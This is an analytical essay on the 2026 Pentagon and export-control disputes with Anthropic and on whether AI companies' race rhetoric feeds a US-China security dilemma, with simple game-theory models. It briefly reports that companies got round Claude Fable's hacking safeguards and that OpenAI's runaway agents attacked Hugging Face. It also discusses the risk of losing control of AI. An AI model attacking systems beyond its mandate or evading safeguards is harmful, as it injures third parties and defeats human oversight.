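American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's model, in 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200m. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance when they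 wrote existing law.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Amodei three days to agree. If he refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the government, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) points out, using that act would have meant that the company was essential to national security. Hegseth was therefore prepared to treat the same product as either essential or dangerous, depending on which would get the Pentagon its terms.

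Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation and had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to media reports in the court record, that operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

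The reasons the courts quoted from the memo concern control over American operations, not a race with China. Presumably, the Pentagon would have tolerated the restrictions more easily if it had thought AI less important in war. But an army could object to a supplier's limits on any weapon, so the disagreement might have arisen without any talk of a race.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and it won in one and lost in the other.

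On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California set aside the designation under a procurement law that defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The Pentagon's 2012 instructions had applied the idea to foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile groups. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing. She relied on undisputed evidence that the company cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. She also noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had written to Amodei about the contract, saying "we are very close here".

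On 25 September, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law in that case covers manipulation of a product by "any person", and the majority held that it does not require a bad motive. The majority reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever. They also found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term rather than for its opinions about regulation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so both rulings can stand.

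The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. On 13 October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Thayer (2026) made a serious case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty would justify switching to another supplier, which Anthropic never disputed and had offered to help with. It is a weaker justification for forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic on non-military work.

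The appeals court's reasoning also applies to other developers, since they all train new versions of their models. In California the government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other AI system whose workings are hard to inspect. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between obeying and becoming a security risk. The trade associations TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had both opposed state AI laws, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. So did employees of OpenAI and Google, in a personal capacity, even though OpenAI had announced a Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic.

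### Export controls on American models

In June 2026 the government used export controls, a tool designed for foreign rivals, on an American product. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a general-use model based on its more powerful Mythos 5, with safeguards to limit its hacking abilities. Amazon and five other companies found a way round the safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. On 12 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model.

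The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, because export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. According to S&P Global, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control agency, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to.

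In this case, the link to foreign rivalry is documented. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Lutnick's letter cited possible use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Anthropic had defended chip controls on much the same grounds, and it is hard to argue that China's army should be denied the chips that produce a powerful model but allowed the model itself.

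Anthropic replied that the workaround exposed only some of Mythos's abilities, and more than 100 security experts asked the government to lift the controls. On 26 June Lutnick let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that, in return, the company promised to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. Four days later, after Anthropic had strengthened Fable's safeguards, Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether.

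OpenAI also limited access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June after discussions with officials, but the government did not impose export controls on it. A competitor had just lost its best products for two weeks, which probably made OpenAI's executives more willing to agree, though this is an inference.

### The senators' letter

Members of both the House and the Senate wrote to the administration about the controls. Representative Liccardo's office (2026) published a House letter on 18 June that described the controls as a significant new use of export law. Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, made a fuller argument on 3 August.

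In the letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), the senators used the argument about the AI race with China against the government. They argued that if Washington can withdraw an American model at any time, for secret reasons, customers and allies will plan for that and may choose Chinese models, which are cheap and can't be switched off by American officials. The senators accepted that the security concerns might have been real but objected to the process, and asked nine sets of questions about standards, legal powers and appeals. They also wanted Congress to write a public framework into law.

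The senators' reasoning is stronger than their evidence. They noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June order, but a share price can rise for many reasons. They also noted that the company OpenAI's agents attacked in July had to investigate the break-in with a Chinese model because American models refused to help. This is a good example of lost business, but the senators only suggested that fear of the government had made American developers so cautious. Unlike most companies that invoke China, the senators did so to ask for more law, arguing that predictable rules would make American models easier to rely on.

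### Did the companies bring this on themselves?

Some officials think Anthropic did. One told Politico, in a remark Kahn quotes, that a company can't say its product "might destroy the world" and then expect the government to stay out. This view has some basis, since in April Anthropic had itself restricted an earlier Mythos model because of its hacking abilities and had briefed officials across the government about them. Amodei had also described AI in 2024 as the means to military superiority over China, so the company has little reason to be surprised when officials treat its models as they treat weapons technology.

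Others would say that the controls were coming anyway. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export, although many of the programmers who wrote it cared about privacy and had not promised to help the United States defeat a rival. In January 2025 Biden's officials wrote a rule that would have required licences to export the most advanced closed models, but Trump's officials dropped it before companies had to comply. The two administrations disagreed about most of AI policy, yet both turned to export controls. Amazon and other companies exposed the weakness in Fable, so the Commerce Department would probably have intervened even if Anthropic had been quieter.

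Amodei gave a third explanation in an angry message to his staff, and later apologised for its tone. He wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not donated to Trump or praised him, had supported regulation and had kept to its limits on military use. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is the largest donor to Trump's super PAC, and OpenAI has had much less trouble with the administration. But compliance alone might explain the difference, because OpenAI also agreed to the Pentagon's terms and to the limits on GPT-5.6, while Amodei turned down a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

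The comparison with OpenAI suggests that the models' abilities led to the restrictions and that Anthropic's refusals and poor relations with the White House made them harsher. The companies' talk of a race may have made officials quicker to see a software release as a matter for export law. But Lutnick reportedly acted because of what foreign intelligence services might do with the models, and he did not need the companies to tell him about Chinese espionage.

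## Does the result amount to a security dilemma?

American officials have restricted chips, and briefly even American models, because they fear what China would do with them. Chinese officials want their own chips because they fear the United States will cut off the supply. This pattern is consistent with a security dilemma, in which each side's precautions frighten the other, and also with several other kinds of conflict.

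| | What drives it | Is the fear justified? | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security dilemma** | Each state arms in case the other does | Mostly not | Reassurance that each side can check |
| **Commercial competition** | Companies want customers | No state's safety is at stake | Nothing has to |
| **Bid for dominance** | At least one state wants power over the other | Yes | Deterrence or defeat |
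| **Threat exaggerated at home** | Groups that profit overstate the danger | Not at first | Better information at home |

Much of the evidence companies give for a race belongs in the second row. If a Chinese open model takes customers from OpenAI, OpenAI loses money, but Americans are no less safe.

The last row draws mostly on *Myths of Empire* (1991), in which the political scientist Jack Snyder examines why great powers so often expand until they have more enemies than they can handle. He argues that a few groups organise because they collect most of the gains from an arms programme or a colony, while everyone else pays a little and hardly notices. Those groups often know more about the foreign threat than anyone else and can describe it to suit themselves. They also trade favours. Before 1914, German heavy industry got a battle fleet, which alarmed Britain, and German landowners got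 grain tariffs, which angered Russia, though neither group had wanted both enemies at once. Snyder adds that leaders may come to believe the stories they tell, or find that the public won't let them abandon those stories.

AI companies fit part of this description. They are few, they stand to gain a lot, and they know more about frontier models than most officials do. But Snyder expected the worst results where a few groups divide up policy among themselves, and he thought open debate in democracies was a fairly good corrective. Nvidia and Anthropic publicly contradict each other about China, and each has a strong reason to expose the other's exaggerations.

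An exaggerated threat can still lead to a real security dilemma. The United States kept building missiles after satellite photographs disproved the "missile gap" in 1961. A year later the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for being so far behind.

### How a warning can come true

The numbers in the table are illustrative rather than estimated. Each state must choose between holding back and racing, and the table gives that state's own score.

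| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

Let *q* be the chance that the rival races. Holding back is then worth an average of 4(1 − *q*), and racing is worth 3(1 − *q*) + 2*q*, or 3 − *q*. Holding back is better only while

4 − 4*q* > 3 − *q*, which means *q* < 1/3.

The limit was one half in the earlier stag hunt, where holding back alone scored 1 instead of 0. Race arguments that stress how terrible losing would be therefore lower the level of suspicion at which racing makes sense to officials, while claims about China's intentions raise officials' suspicion.

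Suppose American officials put *q*, the probability that China races, at 25 per cent. Holding back is worth 3 points and racing 2.75, so they hold back. Then a company that sells military software warns them of a secret Chinese programme, and their estimate rises to 40 per cent. Holding back is now worth 2.4 points and racing 2.6, so they race. The company wins a contract if the United States races, whether or not China does. It therefore gains from pushing the estimate above one third, where racing becomes the better choice, and would lose money by correcting an estimate that is too high.

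If the true chance was 25 per cent, the officials' mistake loses them only a quarter of a point on average. The larger loss comes when China responds. Once Chinese officials see the United States racing, they would get 0 points from holding back and 2 from racing, so they race as well. Each state ends up with 2 points instead of 4. The American officials then conclude from China's new programme that the company was right.

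This account doesn't require the company to lie. It may believe its warning, and the warning may be correct. If it is, officials who ignore it make the worse mistake, because a state loses 2 points by wrongly trusting its rival and only 1 by wrongly suspecting it, at least until the rival responds. Officials who foresee that response should be slower to race. If racing always leads the rival to race too, it is worth only 2 points, and holding back is the better choice until *q* reaches one half.

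China's programme would end up looking the same whether the warning had been accurate or had helped to cause the programme. The order of events and each government's initial aims can help to distinguish the two cases.

### Security or dominance?

A security dilemma requires two governments that mainly want to be safe. American statements make it hard to believe that safety is the United States' main aim. The AI Action Plan opens by describing a race for "global dominance", and Trump wrote in September 2026 that whoever wins AI wins.

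*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a "dominance doctrine" that also fits some of the companies' arguments. Its supporters expect AI to take over AI research, so that even a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. They expect the leader to then develop weapons that could easily disable every rival's defences. Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted to offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would "decisively win". Dario Amodei hoped that democracies could turn their advantage into an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese official could accurately read this as a plan to put China permanently in second place.

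Anthropic had made a similar claim to investors, about companies rather than countries, as a reason to buy shares. In a pitch that the paper quotes, it said that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

Aschenbrenner and Amodei want the United States to win because they fear what China would do if it won. If the first country to build very powerful AI could rule all the others, even a country that wanted only safety would have to try to be first. Wanting security would then lead to the same policy as wanting dominance. Countries would also find it harder to reassure each other than in an ordinary arms race, because no promise made today could bind a country that later became all-powerful.

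China's motives are mixed as well. Its published plans put wide use of AI ahead of a race to AGI, which is consistent with a government that mainly wants growth and security from American pressure. But its military is preparing to use AI in war, and Beijing has not ruled out taking Taiwan by force, which is hard to call defensive from Taiwan's point of view.

*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade institute, as saying that Americans assume other countries "will do to them what they would do to others". That is close to a definition of the security dilemma, but Zhou attributed the fear only to Americans. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society attributed it to both countries. She told Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, that each wants to make sure the other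 "cannot establish a tech chokepoint" over it.

Only one of Robert Jervis's two variables is clear in the case of AI. Offensive and defensive uses are very hard to tell apart, since the same chips can train a model for a hospital or an army. Rendall and colleagues add that AI "escapes easy counting", unlike planes or missiles, so two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead. Whether attack has the advantage is much less certain. Some analysts fear that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make a missile defence that nothing gets through. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat such methods. AI therefore falls somewhere between Jervis's worst case and the milder one in which a state can protect itself without endangering others much.

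An export control whose stated purpose is to keep another country behind is an unusual precaution, because that country has little room to misunderstand its aim, even if fear motivated the control. A neighbour's missiles are more ambiguous, since they might be meant only for defence.

### Looking for the loop

If American companies have helped to create a security dilemma, there should be evidence of a four-step cycle: an American company or official says or does something, people in China read it as hostile, the Chinese government responds, and Americans cite that response as a reason to go further.

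Amodei's September essay, which combined a slowdown with tighter chip controls, supplies the first two links. Two days later, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun was asked about it and complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". An editorial in the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. A few days later, Qi quoted Chinese experts who saw no real difference between Amodei's position and that of the American officials who rejected a slowdown, since in their view both wanted to keep China behind. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said, "No company will actually slow down. They all want others to slow down while ..."

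Stan reported that China's commerce ministry had also condemned the essay as proof that the United States wanted technological hegemony, but the ministry seems to have been replying to an American accusation about distillation. The Global Times and Castillo and Chan both describe its statement that way, and both date it before the essay.

Some of the Chinese criticism should have made the essay seem less threatening. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told the Global Times that technology companies have strong incentives to make AI look more powerful and dangerous than it is. Once people think AI will decide the fate of nations, he said, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" and its valuation rises. American critics of the race argument say much the same. If China's leaders think Amodei is exaggerating to raise money, his essay gives them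 little reason to arm, but newspaper commentary is poor evidence of what they think.

The third link is missing here. Guo announced no measure against the United States. The following weekend, the two governments discussed AI during trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. Within two weeks of the essay, Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI.

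Anthropic's May paper on staying ahead of China got a similar response. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) objected that the paper was "inexplicably ill-timed" and should have called for dialogue. Beijing evidently notices what the company publishes, but a critical article in a state newspaper is a much weaker reaction than a new weapons programme.

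In June and July, Anthropic accused Chinese developers of copying its models on a huge scale through distillation. In September, the FBI and two other security agencies warned of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in AI. By October, the US government had told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI and had imposed sanctions on Chinese companies over stolen trade secrets.

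The ministry promised to take "all necessary measures" in reply, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). But it named none, and the same statement urged Washington to make good use of the new AI dialogue. A company's complaint came before an American measure, which brought a Chinese threat. This sequence is not a complete loop, and American spies may well have known about distillation without Anthropic's help.

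Chips come closest to completing the cycle of action and reaction, through an argument that was supposed to reduce tension. In July 2025, Howard Lutnick defended H20 sales with the chipmakers' theory that selling to China would make it dependent on American chips. The *Financial Times* reported the next month that some Chinese leaders found his remark insulting and that regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20. In September, China reportedly warned companies off another Nvidia chip, and David Sacks took that week's news as proof that China did not need American chips.

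All four links are present, but the last one had a different result than in a classic spiral, where each side responds to distrust by arming. Three months later, Trump responded by offering to sell China a much better chip, the H200.

Americans also disagree about how to respond to China's drive for chip independence. Jensen Huang cites it as a reason to sell chips to China, while Tarun Chhabra cites it as a reason not to. US export controls have strengthened that drive but did not start it, since China set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before the Biden administration's first broad controls.

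*The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes American controls and China's responses as a "snowball effect", and warns that a cornered China will look for leverage elsewhere, perhaps around Taiwan. China's 2025 restrictions on rare earths were an example of such leverage. They alarmed Washington, but they also seem to have helped persuade it to allow sales of the H20 chip to China, so Chinese retaliation does not always lead to tighter American controls.

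China's travel advice to its AI leaders shows how suspicion can spread without lobbying. In early 2025, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal secrets, or that the American government might detain them to use in negotiations. The second fear had a precedent, because Canada had arrested a Huawei executive, Meng Wanzhou, at the United States' request in 2018. An American could read the advice as a sign of a secret programme, and it makes informal contact between researchers harder. But the likely causes of the advice are Meng's arrest and the trade war, which did not result from anything an AI company said.

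In these cases, Chinese officials and newspapers object to what American companies say, but the clearest Chinese measures follow what the American government says or does. A company's words matter most when an official repeats them or makes them policy.

### The case against

The rivalry is older than the lobbying. The United States put Huawei on its export blacklist in 2019, and OpenAI did not begin lobbying until 2023. Facebook was already invoking China in 2018, but it did so to avoid being broken up, which had little to do with either country's military.

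Both governments also have their own reasons to fear each other. If AI companies stopped invoking the rivalry, the United States and China would still disagree about Taiwan and spy on each other, and each would still want the other's military to have less advanced computers. Lobbying could intensify these fears or increase what governments spend in response, but it is unlikely to have created them.

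The two governments also bargain a lot, which states locked in a spiral find difficult. In September 2026, they extended their trade truce by two months and left tariffs, rare earths and technology restrictions to the next round (*Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington*, 2026). Rendall and colleagues count the sale of H200 chips as a sign that the US government has not consistently been racing. That inference is doubtful, because officials such as Sriram Krishnan think selling chips is how the United States wins. The sales are better evidence that Washington does not treat Chinese computing power as an immediate threat to its survival.

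Some companies lobby to ease the tension, usually because it costs them money. Nvidia, for example, wants to sell to China. The companies that signed the open-weights letter opposed restrictions on open models while the administration was considering a ban on Chinese ones. But trade does little to reassure a government that thinks the seller wants to make it dependent, as the reaction to Lutnick's remark shows.

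These objections weaken the claim that companies created a security dilemma more than the claim that one exists. In the dispute over chips, the two countries seem to have real conflicts of interest and also to frighten each other more than those conflicts warrant. China wants its own supply of chips partly because the United States might cut it off, and many Americans want to cut China off partly because it is building its own supply. There is much less sign of a spiral between the two governments in the contest to build the best model, because the Chinese government has not yet organised a programme in response to the American one.

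### A race that China may yet join

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall and colleagues say they don't think China is racing to superintelligence, partly because neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. But they warn that Beijing may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. On this view, the security dilemma in frontier AI is mostly a future danger.

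The first of their three risks is that the United States might lose a race it had provoked. The second is war. Governments that fear falling behind might hand more military decisions to AI to save time, even some about nuclear weapons. They might also misjudge who is stronger, or attack before a rival's advantage becomes permanent.

Rendall and colleagues are cautious about the possibility of an attack on data centres. Officials tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over a technology that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's plans both assume that China would not take that risk.

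The third risk is that people lose control of AI altogether. Racing makes this more likely because it leaves less time for safety research and discourages the two countries from doing it together. The danger would not stop at the border of the country that caused it, and this changes the illustration above. Suppose that any race, by one state or both, costs each of them *k* points because somebody may lose control. Holding back is then better while

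*q* < (1 + *k*)/(3 + *k*).

With no such danger, the limit is one third, as before. If the danger takes 1 point from each state, the limit rises to one half, and at 3 points it rises to two thirds. A shared danger makes restraint easier, but it never makes restraint the best choice against a rival that is certain to race, because a state that holds back alone also suffers from the rival's accident. The shared danger helps only if both governments believe in it, so the *Qiushi* essay's warning about human survival is mildly encouraging.

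The paper is least convincing when it concludes that "only Washington appears to be promulgating the narrative" of a race to superintelligence. That may be true of governments, but some Chinese companies now say openly that they want to build AGI, and American officials would notice this even if no lobbyist told them.

An agreement between the two governments would also not cover every developer. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects aimed at AGI in 37 countries. Most could not compete with OpenAI or DeepSeek today, but cheaper methods might change that.

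### What talks could change

Trump and Xi agreed in Washington in September 2026 to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments published nearly identical texts, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI, while the Chinese text still uses AI, although the White House said that the two sides had agreed on the new term. This disagreement over the name suggests that the governments will probably need a while to agree on what counts as a dangerous use of the technology.

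Nobody has explained what would count as an incident (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The United States and China also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts told CBS News that the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating, even though the summit produced no major breakthrough (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

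In a speech on 10 November, before Trump's next meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), an aim that fits Jervis's account of the security dilemma. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep them under human control. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan contains no commitment to slow down. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

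An incident channel could be very useful if runaway AI agents attacked another country. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a private company. If runaway agents attacked a Chinese power grid, officials in Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the American government had sent them. A call from American officials might help, provided that Beijing believed them.

The channel would do much less about the race itself. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban crisis, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal kept growing for more than 20 years. Governments can use a hotline to explain that a particular attack was an accident, but they can't use it to find out whether a rival is secretly training a more powerful model.

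Inspections could, if anyone worked out how to do them. As in the earlier stag hunt, let *d* be the chance that inspectors catch a cheat in time. With this section's original scores, holding back is then better while

*q* < (1 + *d*)/(3 − *d*).

If inspectors caught half of all cheats, a state could hold back even if it thought its rival had up to a 60 per cent chance of racing, compared with one third without inspectors. Companies would also gain less from exaggerating, because officials could check their warnings about secret programmes against the inspectors' reports.

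A system of inspectors counting chips in large data centres might not last. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware, which the inspectors would miss. Governments may also refuse to let foreign inspectors into the data centres that serve their armies.

The paper therefore presents safety research as more promising, since a country can share it without a treaty. No state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligent system. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing methods for controlling AI would also protect both countries, and would be better evidence of peaceful intentions than a speech.

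The comparison is limited because some safety research also makes AI more useful, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more powerful. Training models on human feedback began partly as a way to make them do what people want, and it also made ChatGPT possible. Each government would have to decide which methods it could share without helping the other catch up, and the companies that own those methods would want to influence that decision.
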